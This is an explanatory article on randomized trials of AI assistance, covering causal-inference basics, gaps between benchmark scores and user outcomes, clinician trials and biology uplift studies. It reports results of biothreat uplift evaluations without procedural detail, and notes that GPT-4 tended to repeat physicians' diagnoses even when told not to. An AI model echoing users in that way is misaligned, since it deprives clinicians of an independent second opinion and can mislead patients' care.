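# Randomized controlled trials as a way to evaluate AI assistance

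## What does a randomized trial of AI assistance measure?

A randomized controlled trial (RCT) is an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people, tasks or sites to conditions, so that they can attribute later differences to the condition. In a trial of AI assistance, participants in one condition, or arm, can use a given AI system, while those in the other work without it or with a different one. The researchers then compare what the two arms achieved. Medical researchers have tested drugs this way for decades, and in recent years the design has been applied to chatbots, coding assistants and diagnostic systems because it measures how people's work changes when they have the AI.

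A hospital that wants to know whether a diagnostic assistant would help its doctors will probably find benchmark results first. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which a model is scored alone, with no user involved. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced such a result for MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses and debate them before choosing one. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians scored 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet search, according to Park (2026) in the Korean news article *Better Than a Doctor*. Park also relays the objection that the physicians were internists and general practitioners, while real hospitals give cases this difficult to specialists or teams.

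Even with specialists in the comparison, the figures would not show how well the hospital's doctors would diagnose with the system's help, because they compare the system working alone with doctors working without it. A doctor who has the system might overrule it when it is right, follow it when it is wrong, or leave out an important symptom when describing the case. The cases were also simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the exercise did not establish patient outcomes. To learn whether the system helps, the hospital would have to give it to a randomly chosen group of its doctors and compare their diagnoses with those of the rest. Microsoft has partnered with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston for a study with actual patients.

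### Two outcomes for every doctor

Statisticians define the effect of an assistant as the difference between two potential outcomes. For a doctor, these could be Y(1), the number of cases she would get right with the AI, and Y(0), the number she would get right without it. The effect of the AI on her is then Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both numbers for the same doctor on the same cases at the same moment, which Paul Holland called the "fundamental problem of causal inference" (cited in Athey and Imbens, 2016, *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*). Researchers therefore aim to estimate the average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over all the people or tasks studied.

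The obvious way to estimate the AI's effect is to take the mean score of doctors who have the AI and subtract the mean score of doctors who don't. Whether this works depends on how the doctors got the AI. In an invented example, suppose a hospital has 100 doctors who would each see 20 cases.

| Doctors | Number | Right without AI, Y(0) | Right with AI, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 16 | 15 | −1 |
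| Average | 60 | 10 | 12 | +2 |

The average treatment effect is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 2 = +0.8 cases per doctor. Now suppose the hospital offers the AI to anyone who wants it, and all the strong doctors use it while all the average doctors decline. The users get 15 cases right and the non-users get 10, so the AI appears to add five cases, although each user would have gotten 16 right without it. The apparent gain of five is the sum of the AI's real effect on its users (−1) and the existing gap between the two groups (16 − 10 = 6). The example exaggerates a common pattern. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards, early adopters tend to be more skilled or more motivated than other people, which inflates the apparent benefit of AI in studies that merely observe who uses it.

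If the hospital instead draws 50 doctors at random for the AI arm, it should expect 20 strong and 30 average doctors in each arm. With that mix, the AI arm averages 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 12 = 13.2 cases and the other arm averages 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 10 = 12.4. The difference is 0.8, which is the true value.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman proved in 1923 that this holds in general, and Ding's *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the proof. Every doctor has the same chance of landing in the AI arm, whatever her potential outcomes. Averaged over all possible draws, the mean of the AI arm therefore equals the mean of Y(1) over all 100 doctors, and the mean of the other arm equals the mean of Y(0). The first mean minus the second is the average treatment effect.

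Ding's textbook also shows how far a comparison can be from the true effect without random assignment. In a simulation with 500 patients, the treatment is harmful on average, with an effect of about −0.5. When a "perfect doctor" knows exactly which patients will benefit and treats only those, the difference between treated and untreated patients is +2.17. When a doctor who knows nothing decides by coin flip, the difference is −0.55.

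Neyman's result is about the average over all possible draws, so the estimate from a single trial can still be wrong. If 24 of the 40 strong doctors are assigned to the AI arm, the hospital will estimate a gain of 1.52 cases; if 16 are, it will estimate 0.08. An imbalance at least that large occurs in roughly 15% of draws. Athey and Imbens recommend preventing this kind of error by stratifying, which means randomizing separately within groups such as "strong" and "average". In the invented hospital, that would fix the split at 20 and 20 and give an estimate of 0.8 every time. Real doctors within a group differ, so some error always remains.

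The notation is valid only if one doctor's score does not depend on whether her colleague has the AI, and "with the AI" means the same thing for everyone. Both assumptions can fail in AI trials because colleagues share advice that came from a chatbot, an effect known as spillover, and companies update their models while a trial is running.

A trial of AI assistance randomizes access to the assistant, and participants decide for themselves how much to use it. The standard analysis, called intention-to-treat, compares participants by the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they complied. It keeps a doctor in the AI arm even if she never opened the assistant. Dropping her would let self-selection back in, since doctors who ignore an assistant are unlikely to resemble those who use it.

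### Person alone, AI alone, person with AI

Studies of AI assistance can measure how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well people do with the AI. A benchmark measures the AI alone. The Microsoft figures add a score for physicians alone. A two-arm trial measures people alone and people with the AI, and researchers can add the AI's solo score with little extra work by running it on the same cases.

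*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) names the two comparisons that matter most. "Human augmentation" means people with AI outperform people alone. "Human-AI synergy" means people with AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone. If the assistant in the invented hospital could solve 17 of the 20 cases alone, the hospital would have augmentation (13.2 against 12.4) but fall well short of synergy (13.2 against 17).

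The literature as a whole shows roughly the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up from the same research group, pooled 1,955 results and found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect. In the 171 results that also included a score for the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older, non-generative AI, found a gain of 0.64 on the first comparison and a shortfall of 0.23 on the second.

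In both of the 2026 comparisons, more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling noise, so neither average is a good forecast for any particular hospital. The comparison a reader needs depends on the decision. A hospital whose doctors will keep making the diagnoses should compare doctors with the AI to doctors without it. The AI's score on its own matters when someone proposes letting the system handle a type of case by itself, or when doctors who have the system do worse than they would by copying its answers.

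### What chance can assign

The hospital could randomize people, tasks or sites. Randomizing people is the simplest option, where each doctor either has the assistant or does not. If the hospital randomizes tasks, each case is randomly assigned to be handled with or without access to the AI. Each doctor then contributes to both arms, which helps when participants are few and expensive, but what she learns from the AI on one case may affect how she handles the next.

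Randomizing sites means that whole wards, clinics or teams either get the assistant or don't. Athey and Imbens explain the usual reason with a school example. A programme for some children in a classroom may affect their classmates, so it can make sense to treat the whole classroom alike. The same reasoning applies to an office where people read each other's drafts.

Randomizing whole hospitals makes the experiment smaller than the number of doctors suggests. Suppose six hospitals with 100 doctors each take part, and three of them get the AI. There are only 20 ways to choose three hospitals out of six. One standard test calculates the share of possible assignments that would have produced a difference at least as large as the real one if the AI had no effect. That share, the p-value, cannot fall below 1/20, or 0.05, however large the difference is and however many doctors each hospital employs.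 With eight hospitals, four in each arm, there are 70 possible assignments and the minimum drops to about 0.014. Analysts who treat the 600 doctors in the six-hospital trial as if each had been randomized separately will report far more certainty than the trial supports.

In a parallel design each participant stays in one arm throughout, while in a crossover design each participant works under both conditions in random order. A crossover compares each participant with herself, which removes differences between participants from the comparison. This matters in the invented hospital, where strong and average doctors differ by six cases unaided and the AI changes the average by less than one.

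Testing the same person under both conditions does not solve the fundamental problem of causal inference. Ding's textbook uses the example of someone who has a headache, takes an aspirin and feels better. The headache might have gone away without the aspirin, so the person before and the person after count as two different units, each with one outcome missing. Randomizing the order of the conditions deals with changes over time, such as practice or fatigue, because these then affect both conditions equally.

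Randomizing the order does not remove carry-over, where the first condition changes how people perform in the second. Suppose half the doctors have the AI first, and the session teaches each of them enough to solve one more case later without it. The average unaided score then rises by half a case, and the estimated benefit falls from 0.8 to 0.3. If the session instead made them less attentive, their unaided scores would fall and the trial would overestimate the benefit. Drug trials can often wait for a drug to leave the body before the second period begins, but waiting does not reliably make doctors forget what they learned. Crossovers therefore suit short tasks with fresh cases in each period, while parallel arms are better for questions about learning or habit.

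### Four kinds of validity

Methodologists sort the ways a trial can mislead into four types of validity problem, following a 2002 textbook by William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell. Construct validity is how well a study measures what it claims to measure. If a trial scores "writing quality" by word count, a chatbot can raise the score by making the text longer but no better. Internal validity is the degree to which the AI alone caused the difference between the arms, and it suffers when people in the no-AI arm use a chatbot at home. External validity is how well the result holds for other people, tasks, settings and systems. A finding about law students using last year's model may not hold for law firm partners using this year's. Statistical conclusion validity is how well the data support the claim. A trial with only 30 people in each arm will usually miss a real effect of moderate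 size.

Random assignment mainly improves internal validity. Even flawless randomization cannot fix a bad outcome measure or guarantee that a result generalizes. Athey and Imbens note that people who consent to join an experiment may differ from those who refuse. They add that studies without randomization have the same weakness, so it is hardly a reason to prefer those studies.

### How the "uplift study" got its name

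Randomized experiments have a long history in agriculture and medicine. Neyman and the statistician Ronald Fisher worked out much of the theory in the 1920s and 1930s, and Donald Rubin extended it in the 1970s. Economists adopted the method later, first in some large experiments on health insurance and income support and then, from around 2000, in many trials in poor countries. Researchers in human-computer interaction adopted it to compare tools and interfaces. Trials of AI assistance borrow from all of these fields.

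AI safety researchers have their own name for the method because they began with a narrower worry, that AI could help people cause harm. The AI Safety Institute (2024), a British government body, listed "human uplift evaluations" among its methods and defined them as assessments of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI randomly assigned 50 biology experts and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4, then its leading model. It reported "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

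Results with later models vary. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists several studies that found no significant uplift. It also lists a 2026 study in which 57 novices were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success on computer-based tasks may not carry over to laboratory work, so *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) had participants carry out a common procedure in a working laboratory, with either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT o1.

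The word has since spread to trials of ordinary work, where "uplift" means how much access to an AI system changes human performance. Usage still varies. OpenAI has applied the term to the improvement of one model version over another, in a comparison without human participants, and marketing analysts use "uplift modelling" to mean predicting which customers will respond to an offer.

The larger objection to "uplift" is that it implies performance improves. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, an interview study with practitioners, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) accept "human uplift study" as the consensus label but call it a misnomer in the same footnote, because some trials find no improvement. The AI Safety Institute's 2024 document had already warned that language models are frequently wrong and may even degrade what a novice can do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled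 Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes replacing "uplift" with "treatment effect", which doesn't imply a direction. The older label remains in use, so an "uplift study" can report zero or negative uplift.

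## How well do benchmark scores predict what users gain?

Researchers can test how well a benchmark predicts what users gain by scoring a model alone on a set of tasks and then having people use it on the same tasks. They have done this with doctors, members of the public and biology novices. The model alone usually did better than the people using it, and in one large trial people with a chatbot did worse than people without one.

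### Physicians with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial of this kind, run in late 2023. Fifty physicians in general specialties, about half of them still in training, each had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, which are written cases used in place of real patients. Half the physicians could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and the other half had only the usual resources.

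The vignettes described real patients and had never been made public, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which arm an answer came from, so the result reflects the physicians' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses.

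Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Allowing for differences between physicians and between cases, the researchers estimated a benefit of 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from −4 to 8. They also ran the six cases through GPT-4 alone three times each, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, and its median score was 92%. They estimated that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without AI, but that estimate is based on only 18 answers and has a wide confidence interval, from 2 to 30. Still, a hospital that used GPT-4's solo score to predict how much it would help physicians would have expected a gain of far more than 2 points.

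All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the chatbot, so they had not simply ignored it. Goh and colleagues suspect that prompting explains the difference, since the researchers had tuned their prompt and the physicians had no training in writing one. That is plausible, but the scores would look the same if GPT-4 had given physicians good answers and they had rejected them.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the evidence gathered since then is surprisingly limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched the literature up to June 2025 and found ten eligible studies of people working with language models on clinical tasks. Two of them used a composite score for diagnosis or management, and together they showed a gain of 4.9 points. The predicted range for a new setting was −32 to +41 points, too wide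 to show whether AI would help or harm. In studies that also scored the AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always outperform it.

### Members of the public with three chatbots

Unlike doctors, patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues tested what happens when patients, rather than doctors, consult a chatbot. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls the trial the largest user study of its kind. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man who develops a severe headache on a night out and a new mother who is constantly breathless. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people to handle a scenario with one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or with whatever they would normally use at home. Most people without a chatbot used a search engine, according to Science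 News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Participants then named the condition they suspected and chose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. The technology news site VentureBeat reports figures from the paper showing that participants who used those models named one in at most 34.5% of cases, against 47.0% for the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so 44.2% of the time. A general practitioner who co-authored the trial writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing where to seek care.

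The transcripts help explain the drop. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway but did not say where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed. Small differences in wording mattered too. Science News describes two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, who both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever got the correct advice to seek emergency care. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room.

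GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, nearly twice as often as participants gave one as their final answer. Some participants did not notice the right suggestion or had forgotten it by the end. Others could not pick it out because the chatbots often mixed good suggestions with bad ones.

By these figures, about three in ten of the right diagnoses were lost before the chatbot named them (from 94.9% to 65.7%), and nearly half of the rest were lost between the chatbot's text and the participant's answer (from 65.7% to 34.5%). This split is approximate because the middle figure is for GPT-4o alone and some participants may have named a condition that their chatbot never mentioned.

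### From the model's answer to the user's outcome

A user benefits from a model's answer only if several steps succeed. She has to ask with a good enough description of the problem, receive a correct answer to the question she actually asked, understand it, correctly decide to rely on it, and act on it. In the invented example below, the model is right 95% of the time when it has a good description, and the user succeeds at each of her own steps 90% of the time.

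| Step | Success at this step | Cases still on course |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | 90% | 90% |
| Receiving | 95% | 86% |
| Understanding | 90% | 77% |
| Judging | 90% | 69% |
| Acting | 90% | 62% |

A benchmark measures only the "receiving" row, usually with a complete and well-worded question. A perfect model would raise the final figure from 62% to 66%. If the model stayed the same, the figure would be 77% if users managed 95% on each of their four steps, and 39% if they managed 80%.

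The table covers only cases where the user is right because the model was, but users can also find the right answer on their own. If everyone whose chat went wrong then did as well as they would have without a chatbot, the chatbot arm would score at least as high as the control arm, no matter how many of the model's correct answers failed to reach users. In the Oxford trial, it scored at least 12.5 points lower. Some participants must therefore have done worse than they would have without the chatbot, either because it misled them or because they used it instead of a web search that would have worked. Researchers study the tendency to follow a machine's wrong suggestions separately, under the name automation bias.

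The Oxford trial also measured only what participants said they would do about an invented illness. A person in real pain might describe it less well or take the advice more seriously.

### Simulated users

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a second language model play the user. The Oxford team tried this on their own scenarios. They told a model to act as a patient, use lay language and avoid drawing on medical knowledge, then had it consult the same three chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. The human control group managed 47.0%, so a developer relying on the simulation would have concluded that the chatbots help people. In the trial, people who used the chatbots did worse than the control group.

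Similar gaps appear outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start, pushed back less when a conversation went wrong, and tended to rate the agent more favourably than people did. Like the people in this study, the Oxford participants did not volunteer everything at the start.

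Tests with simulated users can underestimate or overestimate how well an AI agent does with people, so developers can't correct the results just by lowering every score. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans on tasks they never completed with simulated users. They succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people on tasks that had a 60% success rate in simulation.

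### Novices in biology

Some tasks require manual skill as well as the right answer, and laboratory biology is the best-studied example. Language models do very well on written tests in this field. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of practical troubleshooting, the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within the experts' own specialties. AI safety researchers want to know whether a novice using such a model could carry out the laboratory work that the model can describe.

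The 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had five employees in each arm. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 completed the procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Even if the model made no difference, random assignment would put at least three of the four successes in the AI arm about 26% of the time. Staff also gave hints to participants who got stuck, which would tend to obscure any difference between the arms.

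Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five laboratory tasks, a harmless stand-in for making a virus. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

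A panel of biology experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of people would finish with the models and 12% without. Both figures were far too high, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The other outcomes lean towards a small benefit. On the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the AI arm than in the other arm. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

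Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without models grew more convinced that one would have helped. Heavy users of the models did no better at keeping cells alive than light users. Novices may also miss mistakes in a model's answers that an expert would catch. All of this fits the idea that the novices lacked more than knowledge, but the trial did not test any of these explanations directly.

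With similar models and the work kept on a screen, the benefit is much easier to see. The 2026 study of 57 novices that made them about four times as accurate comes from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The fourfold figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose from about 5% to 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models as well, which put them ahead of the experts' 22.2%. (The study was not fully randomized. Ten of the participants simply alternated between having the models and not having them.)

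On most of the tests, models alone still scored higher than novices who were using them. On one test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. A few participants had found some of that exam's questions posted in full online, which may explain part of the novices' advantage. The models alone also had to answer from a single prompt, while the novices had ample time, several models to compare and a web browser. An "AI alone" score depends on how hard researchers try to get good answers from the model.

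### Augmentation and synergy

H is the score of people alone, A is the score of the AI alone, and C is the score of people with the AI. Augmentation is C − H, and synergy is C minus the larger of H and A. The table gives both for some of the results above and for two more from an image and text classification experiment discussed in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024).

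| Task | H | C | A | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' vignettes (Goh and colleagues) | 74 | 76 | 92 | +2 | −16 |
| Public naming a condition (Oxford trial) | 47.0 | 34.5 at most | 94.9 | −12.5 or worse | −60.4 or worse |
| Novices on a test about human pathogens (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4 | 41.3 | 41.1 (average model) | +30.9 | +0.2 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55 | 69 | 73 | +14 | −4 |
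| Identifying birds (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81 | 90 | 73 | +9 | +9 |

The last two rows come from a single experiment with the same interface and pool of participants. A benchmark would have given the AI 73% on both tasks. People gained more from it on hotel reviews, but they achieved synergy only on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse than the AI tend to overrule it when it is right.

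The pattern held across the 106 experiments in their meta-analysis, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Combinations also did worse on decisions, where participants chose from fixed options, than on creative work such as writing or making images. The average for creative work was slightly positive, but it was based on only 34 results, and the true average could easily be zero.

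The follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, drew on almost entirely different studies and found that people gained more over working alone where the AI alone was stronger than they were. Comparing a model's solo score with the scores of the people who would use it therefore gives some information about whether they will benefit, but it is a poor guide to how much. The physicians in the first row had access to a model that scored 16 points higher than their unaided colleagues, but they gained about 2 points.

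People also did better in studies where the AI handled some parts of a task and the person handled others. Gains were also larger in studies where the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found that explanations made no significant difference. The *AutoAnalysis* team treats all of these patterns as hypotheses for future experiments, because the studies differed in many ways at once and the team ran many comparisons. Only 54 of roughly 450 experiments had measured the AI alone. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger benefits over people alone, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

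### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still useful because they need fewer resources than trials and are easy to repeat. Goh and colleagues needed 50 physicians to estimate the effect of GPT-4 on doctors, but only 18 runs of a prompt to estimate GPT-4's own score. Anyone with the cases could repeat those runs on a newer model within a day. Trials take longer, so their results can be outdated when they are published. The Oxford team tested models that were state of the art in late 2024, but developers had long since replaced them when the team published in February 2026.

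The general practitioner on the Oxford team replies in Gavi that studies of newer chatbots for directing patients to care point to the same problems. A model that is already right 95% of the time on one of the five steps also has little left to gain there, which suggests caution. But newer models may improve the other steps, for instance by asking about a missing symptom or putting the most urgent possibility first. The old trials can't show whether they do, so new ones are needed.

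The trial results can also be used to argue that developers should redesign the tool. If the AI alone scores 92% and doctors using it score 76%, the fault may lie in how the two work together. The Oxford researchers partly agree. According to the AI news site The Decoder, they expect that a medical chatbot for the public would have to manage the conversation and request information itself, since patients lack the expertise to steer it. Goh and colleagues propose training doctors to write prompts or building ready-made prompts into hospital software.

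Others would go further and let the AI handle some cases alone. Microsoft's MAI-DxO far outperformed physicians on very hard simulated cases, which makes that look more reasonable than it did when GPT-4 was new. For a task like reading a standard scan, where the AI gets the same input whether or not a doctor is present, its solo score may be close to the performance patients would get.

Most diagnosis starts from a conversation, though. Goh and colleagues warn against reading their result as support for diagnosis without a physician, because physicians had selected and summarized the facts in every vignette that GPT-4 solved. Removing the doctor means she can't overrule a correct answer, but someone still has to supply those facts. In the Oxford trial, which involved no doctor, the chatbot never named about three in ten of the right diagnoses.

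## What have trials with clinicians found?

Researchers can judge an AI assistant by how clinicians answer written cases, by the notes they keep on real patients, or by whether those patients get better. Patients' health matters most to a hospital, but it is the hardest of these to measure. Serious harm is rare in ordinary care, so detecting a change in it takes thousands of patients. Trials with written cases are much smaller, and several recent ones have found that AI helps.

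### Written cases

The GPT-4 trial in which physicians gained only about 2 points tested diagnosis, but many of a physician's hardest decisions come after it. For example, when a scan shows a 2 cm lump in a patient's lung, the right next step depends partly on whether they are likely to come back for an appointment. Goh's group tested such decisions in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). They randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through five vignettes with or without GPT-4, and revealed the facts of each case gradually.

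Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it. The researchers estimated a benefit of 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) after allowing for differences between physicians and cases. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians using it.

Graders gave credit for correct points and deducted nothing for wrong ones. This favours long answers, which a chatbot makes easy to write. When the researchers adjusted for length, the benefit fell to 3.7 points. That adjustment may go too far, since a better plan can need more words. Separate ratings of possible harm differed little between the arms. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

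In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) reused the vignettes from the diagnostic trial but changed how physicians worked with the model. They wrote a long prompt instructing GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its answers with the physician's and criticize both. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers and scored 85%. The other 43 answered first, then consulted the AI and revised their answers, scoring 82%. The researchers compared both scores with 75% for physicians without AI.

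The trial had no separate control arm, so the 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 physicians who consulted the AI second. The 85% and 75% still come from randomly assigned groups, but physicians who expect a second attempt may try less hard at the first. The rise from 75% to 82% compares the same physicians before and after they consulted the AI, and a second look at the case might have improved some answers without it. After the consultation, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

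The order of answering also affected the model. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, and 3% of the time when GPT-4 went first. GPT-4 tended to repeat the physician's answers, sometimes even when instructed not to, which makes it less useful as a second opinion.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to their redesign, because GPT-4 alone scored about as well in both trials. But only 8% of their physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so experience may explain some of the improvement.

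Physicians can also get that experience through training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan, led by the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, in which physicians trained to use AI scored 71.4% on diagnostic vignettes with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points, far more than in the American trials. Qazi's university, LUMS, says that the 20-hour training covered how to recognize the model's mistakes, and that the study suggests access to AI is not enough without training.

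The trial can't measure the effect of the training, because physicians in both arms had it. Researchers would have to withhold the training from some physicians at random too. The physicians without AI also scored far below the 75% that their American counterparts scored, so they had much more room to improve if the graders' standards were similar. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians using it. But according to LUMS, physicians outperformed it in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and context that the model missed.

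A trial of a specialized tool found no gain in accuracy. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that researchers in Germany and Norway tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool that European regulators have cleared for medical use. They gave 82 physicians, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, three cases of rheumatic disease. Physicians with the tool put the right diagnosis first 33.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% for physicians with their usual resources. Those with the tool took an average of 94 seconds per case, while the others took 206.

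Physicians in the AI arm answered first without the AI tool, Prof. Valmed, and then with it, and their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. Physicians in the control arm, who used ordinary resources, ended up just as accurate. Without that comparison, the rise would have looked like a benefit of Prof. Valmed. Confidence in the AI arm rose more than accuracy, from 39% to 57%, and the researchers saw signs of overreliance, or accepting AI output that is wrong.

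AI does not always save time. In a trial by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, medical students given a language model were more accurate than a control group but took longer, averaging 505 seconds per case compared with 287 for the control group.

### AI Consult in Kenya

In all these trials, someone had already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts. Clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, have to do that themselves, sometimes for five or six patients an hour. Most are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no specialist to consult.

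*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, an assistant that Penda built into its electronic medical record. Each time a clinical officer finishes a field, such as the patient's history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which compares them with Kenyan guidelines and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow means advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that she has to acknowledge before continuing, although she can leave her decision unchanged.

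Penda had to work out when the check should interrupt officers. An early version ran only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Red warnings about gaps in the patient's history also came up too often, so Penda made the rule that triggered them more lenient to keep officers from ignoring the warnings altogether.

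NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. His heart rate was high, so the tool's yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed it without the alert.

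Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether patients benefit overall. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. They randomized the clinical officers, so that 52 had AI Consult for the whole trial and 51 worked without it. Randomizing officers instead of patients avoided carry-over from one patient to the next. The officers knew which arm they were in, but the patients did not.

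The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians then reviewed each reported event. Neither the callers nor the reviewers knew which arm of the trial the patient was in.

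Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%). After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, however, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the data are also compatible with no effect.

The adjusted estimate probably points in the opposite direction from the raw counts because the clinics contributed different shares of each arm's patients. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI arm and 401 to the control arm, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. Suppose that, without the tool, treatment fails for 3.0% of patients at one clinic and 1.0% at another, and that the tool cuts both rates by a fifth, to 2.4% and 0.8%. If three-quarters of the AI arm's patients attend the first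 clinic but only a quarter of the control arm's do, the overall failure rate is 2.0% with the tool and 1.5% without it, so the tool looks harmful even though it helps at both clinics.

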